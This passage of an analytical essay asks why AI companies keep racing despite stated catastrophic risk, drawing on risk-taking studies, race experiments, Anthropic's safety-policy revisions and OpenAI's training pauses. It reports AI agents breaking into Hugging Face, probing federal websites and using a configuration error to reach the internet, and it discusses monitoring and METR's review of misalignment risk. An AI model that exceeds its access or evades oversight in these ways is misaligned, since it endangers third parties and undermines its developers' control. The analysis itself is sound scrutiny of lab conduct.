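March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, compared how decision theorists and executives think about risk. In classical theory, a person choosing between projects considers the average result of each and how widely the results could vary. March and Shapira reviewed studies of managers' attitudes and behavior and found that managers were "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability. Their decisions depended a great deal on which performance target they were focusing on. Managers also insisted that taking risks, which they saw as part of the job, was very different from gambling. Shapira, in *Risk Taking*, later argued that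 corporate managers regularly depart from the consistent weighing of outcomes that economists assume.

The distinction between risk-taking and gambling may be the most useful of these findings for understanding AI executives. Unlike a roulette player, who can't change the odds, a manager who takes a risk presumably expects to improve them by gathering information, hiring good people or changing the plan along the way. Someone who thinks like this sees a high probability of failure as a measure of how hard the job is, and believes it applies mainly to people who would do the job badly. They can therefore name an alarming figure and still feel able to manage the risk. Amodei draws much the same distinction when he objects to treating AI as a throw of dice.

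A leader who believes he can reduce the risk may be right, since people do change the odds of many things. An executive who launches an ordinary product can watch its sales and withdraw it if it sells poorly. But losing control of advanced AI is one of the disasters that executives warn about, so confidence gained from managing ordinary products may not be a good guide. A leader with good grounds for confidence should be able to name the measures that will reduce the risk and say how anyone would know if they had failed.

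Insensitivity to probabilities isn't always a mistake, since the marginal-risk argument doesn't depend on the total risk. A leader who follows that argument and a leader who ignores probabilities would therefore both carry on if their p(doom) doubled. One could tell them apart by giving them evidence about the company's own effect on the risk. If that evidence moved the estimated effect by one percentage point, from reducing the risk to increasing it, the first leader ought to care a great deal, while the second would probably ignore the change.

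March and Shapira's findings are almost forty years old, and they concern managers in general, whose decisions don't usually put human survival at risk. Executives who discuss p(doom) in public are also unusual among managers in thinking about probabilities. But it is easier to discuss a probability than to base decisions on it, and performance targets seem likely to influence decisions at least as strongly in a company trying to beat a rival's latest model.

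### Racing with the risk on the screen

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired online participants in a race where they could see the danger throughout. Each person represented a company competing for "technological supremacy". The main analysis covers 338 people, all of whom had to pass a comprehension test before starting.

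In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

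The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The loser faced no setback. These are the expected earnings in points, from the researchers' formulas, for a player who makes the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
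|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

Two players who always choose Safe do far better than two who always choose Unsafe when the maximum risk is 60 or 90 percent. Yet people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups, compared with 64 percent in the 10 percent group. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they weren't. A separate test of how much risk people liked to take, in which they picked one of six gambles, also didn't predict who would choose Unsafe.

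The participants did not necessarily ignore the risk, since they had an incentive to take it that the table leaves out. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step and has expected earnings of about 99 points instead of 59, despite a 10 percent chance of a setback. The rival has the same incentive, so both can keep adding 10 percentage points of risk at a time until they are in serious danger, even if they never misjudge the odds.

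The 10 percent group is a weak comparison. The researchers added it after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Also, 69 percent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. In a regression that controls for nationality and other background factors, the differences between the groups aren't statistically significant.

The result in the title is also less firm than it sounds. The researchers looked for the effects of rivalry only after their main predictions had failed. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect of being further behind was in the opposite direction.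 The link with the opponent's last move looks stronger. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. But in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, the figure was about 1.3 and narrowly missed significance.

With these reservations, the experiment supports competition as an explanation better than drift. Many participants chose Unsafe in the first round, before any run of good luck could make the risk feel smaller. They also didn't learn whether they would suffer a setback until the race was over, so the near-miss effect had little chance to operate. The experiment shows that a visible risk doesn't stop people from racing, but it can't show what happens to a group that gets through one danger after another.

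AI executives face a different kind of loss from the players in the experiment. A careful player who lost kept whatever they had earned, but in an AI catastrophe, a careful company's staff could die along with everyone else. The players also couldn't talk to each other or agree on a limit, which executives can at least try to do. The contest lasted only about ten rounds, and the prize was very little money.

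*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the race to as many as five companies, but with AI models as the players. In the races with three to five players, Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the size of the group, and the pattern depended on the model, although the harsher payoffs in larger races might be expected to encourage Unsafe play. If every company chooses Safe, each earns about 0.33 points a round in a race of three but loses 0.2 in a race of five, where each would earn 0.8 if all chose Unsafe.

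Treating these models as stand-ins for executives would be a mistake. Pham and colleagues found that models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate the expected payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic or changing the required answer format could change their later choices, even though the game was the same. The human players had at least passed a test of the rules, but a person can pass such a test and still have no clear idea what they stand to lose by playing one more Unsafe round.

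## Company conduct: safety policies, pauses and calls for shared limits

The players in the race experiment could lose a few pounds by choosing Safe, whereas an AI company that holds back a model can lose customers, staff and investors. Its conduct is therefore better evidence of its leaders' beliefs than their interviews are. Safety frameworks are especially useful evidence because companies publish them in numbered versions, so anyone can compare an old promise with its replacement.

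### A test based on policy revisions

Barkett and colleagues propose that researchers record whether each revision of these policies made them stricter or looser, and what had happened shortly before. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and its capability thresholds should become more precise or more demanding. If it is normalizing risk, its revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that let it adjust to its rivals should become more entrenched.

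A harder case to classify would be a company that loosens its policy and openly gives competition as the reason. The revision would follow competitive pressure, as in normalization, but normalization is supposed to happen without people noticing it, and this company would have explained its decision publicly.

The timing of a policy revision alone can also mislead, because rivals do newsworthy things so often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that important competitive events happen once a month on average and serious safety incidents twice a year, both at random. A company that chose its revision dates at random would revise within a month after a competitive event 63 percent of the time, and within a month after a safety incident only 15 percent of the time. Its policy would seem to follow the competition even though neither kind of event caused the revisions. It therefore helps to look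 at what each revision changed and what reason the company gave.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

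The policy consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

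Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with the evaluation nonprofit METR and later led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he recalls hoping that a company that had called a model unsafe without certain protections would try very hard to get them ready. His hope depended only on companies finding it embarrassing to fall short, not on ironclad promises.

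The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions up to July 2026, and Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) gives further details.

| Version | Looser | Stricter | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; fewer fixed rules for testing | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Frequent testing crowded out thorough testing |
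| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for AI that helps state weapons programs | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing | The threats in question don't call for it |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; the toughest security becomes a recommendation to the industry | Regular risk reports; published safety goals | One company can't keep the total risk low |
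| 3.1, April 2026 | Threshold for automated AI research takes the more demanding of two readings | Explicit freedom to pause at any time | Readers found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | The trust that helps govern Anthropic can ask for outside review | None given |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear: new wording of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear | Closer match to the real threat |
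| 3.4, July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Some findings are too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

Anthropic gave competition as the main reason for only one of these revisions, version 3.0. Much of the other loosening followed practical problems. Before version 2.0, for instance, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it doubled the interval in the new version. It argued that rushing tests makes them worse, which may well be right. But Alaska Airlines could presumably also have defended each longer interval between greasings, and Dekker's point was that nobody added up the extensions.

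Barkett and colleagues' test has no category for a company that relaxes a rule because it has become a nuisance, when no rival has acted and nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

Some of the loosening also came just as a rule was about to matter. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. On 10 February 2026 it said that its newest model hadn't reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. The public may have lost less than this suggests, because Anthropic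 had already begun publishing reports on the risk that its models would sabotage its work.

Timing like this would also fit a company that was learning. People who write rules for models that don't exist yet will find the mistakes only when such models arrive. But they should then find some rules too weak as well as some too strict. Anthropic did err on the side of caution at least once. According to its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), it applied the stricter safeguards when it couldn't tell whether its models had passed the threshold for biological weapons.

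### How an emergency exception became the normal case

Anthropic's safety policy has always had an escape clause, and Williams and Freund trace how it widened. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version allowed this if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 no longer treats this as an exception. Anthropic now promises a lower level of protection whatever others do, and will adopt the stronger measures if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

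The change of starting point matters. Two companies willing to match each other's safeguards will both keep them high if they start high and lower them only when the other does, but the same two companies will both stay low if they start low and wait for the other to raise its safeguards. This is the assurance game again, and Anthropic has moved from the first rule to the second, under which another company has to act first. Its defence is that a third company was going to be careless anyway, in which case both rules would have led to the same outcome.

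Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests were too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments that a threshold had been reached. American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection on its own. The research organization RAND had described its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

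The main argument, though, was that if one developer paused to add safeguards and the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. So the company loosened its promise because of a competitive event it expected, and a researcher comparing revisions with past events would miss that cause.

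### Risk reports that weigh danger against benefit

Anthropic has replaced the old limit with a risk report that it publishes every three to six months. In each report, it must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether and why the benefits to the world justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision.

Anthropic must also say if it thinks its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it goes ahead partly because they add little, it must describe what its competitors are doing, what good it expects to do by staying at the frontier, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report.

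This turns the marginal-risk argument into a company procedure. Under it, Anthropic could publish, in one report, its finding that the danger from AI is high and its reasons for releasing another model. Unlike an executive's p(doom), such a report would state the company's own acceptance of risk, and it would be dated, name its approvers and cover specific models. It would also be easier to check than Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible.

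Anthropic has written down some circumstances in which it would hold back. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic cannot yet do so. These are close to the promises that a player in an assurance game should make.

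The conditions are hard to meet, however. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors lapses if even one of them is careless, and Anthropic itself decides whether its evidence about them is strong. It has also made the capability threshold harder to reach. Since July 2026, the threshold doesn't count as crossed if AI has made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress is only holding steady. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and has struggled to define it. That explanation is believable, but a series of reasonable clarifications like this one could still shrink the safety margin.

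### GovAI's researchers on version 3.0

Williams and Freund, who speak for themselves and not for GovAI, at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively but came to see it more positively. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to act, whereas a report with the same bad news won't get the same reaction. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

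In the policy's favor, Williams and Freund compare three things Anthropic could have done. It could have kept its promise and paused, which in its own view would have meant giving up the position from which it does safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but this would have tempted it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could have dropped the promise and said why. They prefer the third. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and that no other frontier company explains its decisions about internal models in a structured way.

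They were less troubled than others partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If they are right, the company's conduct hasn't drifted much, since it would have carried on under either version. But that would also make the 2023 promise poor evidence of what the company's leaders were willing to give up, and people who believed it would have reason to be careful with newer promises.

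### Drift in direction, choice in form

Taken alone, the changes to the escape clause look like drift. The clause began as an emergency exception, was later broadened, and then disappeared because the rule it qualified no longer existed. Many of the smaller changes also suggest drift.

But every policy change has a date, and nearly every one has a published reason. That formality alone doesn't rule out drift, since NASA followed its procedures too. NASA's engineers, however, thought each time that the shuttle was safe enough to fly, whereas Anthropic wrote version 3.0 of its policy to cover the possibility that the risk would be unacceptable and it would continue anyway. A belief that everything is fine can't explain that decision, which came from competition and a conviction that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier.

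Drift is a reasonable explanation for the smaller revisions, even if conviction and competition explain the big rewrite. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have decided in October 2024 to accept more risk of catastrophe so that the company could test half as often.

Anthropic's rivals had written similar exceptions before its version 3.0. OpenAI reserved the right, in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, to check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and to stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind recommended certain protections to the whole industry in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, and said its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. Anthropic took much the same position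 a year later.

Anthropic had broadened its own clause in October 2024, so three leading companies adopted a competitive exception within about six months. Barkett and colleagues would expect normalization to produce this entrenchment, but one would equally expect it if each company feared being the only one to keep a promise. OpenAI's condition that it stay safer than the rival is a real restraint, but a weak one if the rival keeps becoming less safe.

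### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's response to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence against the view that no developer will ever slow down on its own.

OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) lists several pauses of different lengths. Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then cleared other work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post appeared.

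A newspaper headline about a two-week pause is misleading because OpenAI never stopped all its training, and some work stopped for longer than two weeks.

OpenAI's two reasons were the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had committed in that document to pausing development at this level. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although the incident had shown how urgent they were.

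By Barkett and colleagues' test, this looks like learning, because new information about danger led to stricter practice. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some runs with tools uncovered. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools above a certain level of capability. The system was meant to raise an alert within half an hour of detecting something worrying. If staff couldn't establish within another half hour that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needed roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

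That is a large and permanent expense, and Rasmussen would expect people to look for ways to reduce it. In a year without incidents, a manager could save a lot of money by monitoring only a sample of the work. Whether OpenAI is still paying the full cost in 2028 will be better evidence about drift than whether it paid in the month after a scandal.

The end of the pause is less reassuring. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical capabilities, and Axios reported the model's release in early September, less than four weeks later. OpenAI may have met its own standard by then, as it had been working on the new controls since July, but it was also changing that standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Anthropic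 had also rewritten its policy as the next threshold approached. OpenAI spoke of going beyond its old framework, and comparing what the old and new versions require for a model like Astra would show whether it did.

*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports doubts that people raised online. Some asked what evidence outsiders could see that the safeguards were adequate. Others suspected marketing, or wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, though Astra's strong results make it unlikely that Astra was such a failure.

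OpenAI's commercial position makes the pause more impressive. Liu cites reports that OpenAI's revenue had reached $6.7 billion in the second quarter while its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion, and that investors were disappointed. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. A company that cared only about catching up would have had a strong reason to keep training. But Altman said the pause would affect later releases and that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon, so it had delayed most of the commercial harm.

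A second pause followed in September. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted training of its latest models hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites that summer. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Reuters reported on 24 October that training had resumed, so the pause lasted about four weeks.

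OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. Three days after the disclosure, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal to work toward.

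Even if both pauses had stopped everything, the total delay would have been about six weeks, very little compared with the almost fourfold slowdown in Gan's illustrative model.

The pauses count against a strict version of the competition explanation, in which no company ever stops alone. They fit conviction, because new evidence of danger changed what OpenAI did, but they also fit drift, in which an accident brings only temporary caution. To tell conviction from drift, one would need to know what OpenAI requires before it resumes. Requirements that get stricter as the models get stronger would suggest that the company is responding to danger, while pauses that get easier to end each time would suggest that pausing has become part of the routine.

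### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

Anthropic didn't join OpenAI's pause in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require one. Yet Liu reports that Anthropic had disclosed three intrusions by its own models during safety tests in July.

In October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had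 withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is some of the best evidence for drift in the record, although METR wasn't writing about drift. If the models are safe because their capabilities are limited, the safety margin shrinks whenever Anthropic succeeds at its main business, building more capable models, even if nobody cuts a test or relaxes a rule. And if the company's methods might not detect the change, Anthropic could come close to the boundary of acceptable performance while still reporting that the risk was low. Amodei's high estimate of the total risk wouldn't help the people who write those reports notice this.

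METR's findings also fit a company acting on its convictions with imperfect tools. Anthropic published the report and let an outsider see withheld material and criticize the result, which a company trying to hide its position would be unlikely to do.

### Agreeing on a limit

By August all the frontier companies had adopted the word "pacing" and, Axios reported, signed a joint letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

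Altman and Brockman made the most specific proposal on 30 November. They suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They proposed perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

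Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's figures, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

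The objection seems sound, but a company that wanted to avoid any limit could also have raised it. Publishing the figures is the more informative part of the reply, because it shows rivals where the company stands and so gives up some of the secrecy that makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Still, neither company has yet held anything back under the proposal.

American competition law may be an obstacle to shared limits. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. In November, nonprofits sued largely the same companies for refusing to stop.

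Companies could use antitrust law as an excuse not to act. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, a sensible request from someone who wants to coordinate and fears being sued. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Even without an exemption, antitrust law doesn't stop a company from pausing on its own or a legislature from setting limits for all companies at once.

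### Lobbying against binding rules

A law would solve the problem that executives describe, because it would apply to every developer in the country, carry penalties, and leave no grounds for accusing companies of forming a cartel. A leader who would slow down if rivals did should therefore want such a law, especially one that requires audits, which would show what the others are doing.

OpenAI's record is hard to reconcile with this. Besides lobbying in California and Europe, the company has tried to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts, according to Bores, quoted by Axios. OpenAI responds that it is working on safeguards that governments haven't yet required, such as a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. A company might also have honest reasons to oppose a particular bill, such as badly designed audits or requirements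 that differ from state to state.

That defence would be stronger if a national law were on the way. But the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and Trump told reporters later that month that the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. A company risks little by asking for a slowdown that the federal government has ruled out, while opposing state laws that might pass has a practical effect.

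Williams and Freund make a milder version of the same criticism of Anthropic. They argue that if the core problem is collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation, though they recognize that the politics are difficult. Anthropic's current policy requires it to account for this lobbying whenever it uses competitors' conduct to justify a release, so future risk reports should make the criticism easier to check.

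### Conduct that separates the explanations

Calls for shared limits are consistent with almost every explanation, even ideology, since a leader who believed superintelligence was humanity's destiny might still prefer it to arrive safely. A short pause after a public scandal isn't much more informative, because even a company that thought the danger exaggerated would want to reassure its customers and the government.

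Opposition to audits is more useful evidence because it counts against the claim that only a lack of trust keeps the companies going. A company that preferred racing to a slowdown that everyone followed would be expected to oppose audits. If a company loosens a rule shortly before it would bind, without mentioning any rival, that points toward drift. If it publishes an argument about rivals when it loosens the rule, that points toward competition and conviction. The case for conviction would be clearer if the company then tightened the rule once those rivals had become more careful.

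Nobody has been able to observe that last step, because no group of rivals has yet verifiably slowed down. OpenAI came closest to creating an opportunity to observe it in August, when it stopped part of its training and said so. Anthropic responded that it did not need to do the same.

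## What staff, surveys and reporters say about belief inside the labs

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic three weeks after OpenAI explained its August pause, and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives."

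Coxon gave different explanations for why people at OpenAI and Anthropic who believe in the danger keep building. He thinks many people at OpenAI haven't deeply taken in what is at stake. He thinks people at Anthropic have, but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. If he is right, drift models could describe much of OpenAI's staff fairly well, while Anthropic is knowingly gambling under pressure from rivals.

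In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that companies under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He objected to the race itself, which he called a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack."

Several people who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied to Coxon that he put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI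 companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

Anthropic's course is hard to explain by drift alone. Barkett and colleagues list false assurance from past success among the causes of normalized deviance, but the person in charge of solving alignment has said publicly that there is no plan for the hardest part of it. Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree about the danger but disagree about whether someone who sees it should stay.

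Coxon is more credible about his own sincerity than about Anthropic's inner workings, since he had worked there for only four months. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and still owned a stake in OpenAI, so he could only lose money by damaging confidence in the industry. His large audience doesn't make him more reliable. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that his posts drew more than 100 million views while a very similar resignation in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and that a claim can spread just because people keep seeing it.

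### Accounts of slipping standards

Jan Leike's statement on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 is the testimony that best fits drift. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," describing commercial work pushing safety work aside over time, much as Rasmussen would expect. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned the same month amid disputes over how much priority safety should have.

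Both men still build AI, Leike at Anthropic and Sutskever at Safe Superintelligence, which he founded. They apparently objected to how OpenAI was building it and thought they could do better elsewhere. Coxon, by contrast, said he was leaving the industry.

Some departures are hard to classify. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril", which fits almost any explanation. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, whose job was to ensure that human-level AI benefits everyone. The announcement of such a change looks much the same whether the company has lost interest in the work or other teams now do it.

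People who haven't left have made more detailed complaints. On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which they asked the American government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The list of signatories, as copied that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Seventy of the signatories had left comments.

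In comments by three AI company employees, competition and drift appear together. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought competition was forcing all the companies to minimize their work on catastrophic risks. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace was dangerous yet, but had seen it pressure companies to cut corners. Grace Atwood, also of Anthropic, wrote that safety gets "momentary attention before it's right back to the race again." Cook and Rasmussen described a similar temporary caution in hospitals.

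The signatories are self-selected, since people who sign a statement about racing think racing is a problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei signed it and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so it wasn't purely a protest by staff. The Decoder noted that the signatories also disagree with one another. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expects AI to turn out well but thinks the risk of catastrophe deserves serious attention. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's course "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do", especially without international rules. She wrote this while working there, which shows that staff as well as executives can describe the danger in such terms and keep working at the labs.

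### Whether executives are more worried than their staff

Marks also wrote that among AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Two months later, Mills (2026) reported what sounds like the opposite in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources told her about debates inside the two companies over unreleased models that had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

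Marks and the employees Mills cites could both be right. Marks may have been thinking of senior researchers, while the employees were complaining about the people who run the business. An executive could also worry a lot about AI in general without knowing how the latest model behaved in testing. An investigator could check this by finding out which test results had reached the executives before each release decision.

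OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. These replies don't settle the matter. Mills's sources are anonymous, and nobody knows what share of employees they speak for. But if a company's staff are arguing about whether to release a model or train another, the company hasn't stopped noticing the danger.

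### Who leaves and who stays

People who resign in public are a selected group, more worried than most of their colleagues or angrier at their employer, and able to afford to leave. Staff who remain are selected too, much as founders are, so their agreement that it's better to work inside a lab is weak evidence for that view.

Researchers who resign in protest may also contribute to the drift they object to. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 researchers would object to dropping a safety test. If half of the objectors quit and nobody replaces them, the share who would object falls from 40 percent to 25 percent (20 of 80). The company has become more willing to drop the test even though nobody has changed their mind.

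Some people who are worried about AI join the labs rather than leave them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's models. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee the week Coxon resigned. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. Joining is as considered a judgment as leaving but attracts far less attention, so a reader who knows only about the resignations will overestimate how many insiders think the work should stop.

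### Surveys of researchers and the public

A survey avoids some of these problems because researchers choose whom to ask. The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

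*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median and mean for one of these questions and compares them with answers from a Harvard audience. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds an estimate from users of the forecasting website Metaculus.

| Who answered | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
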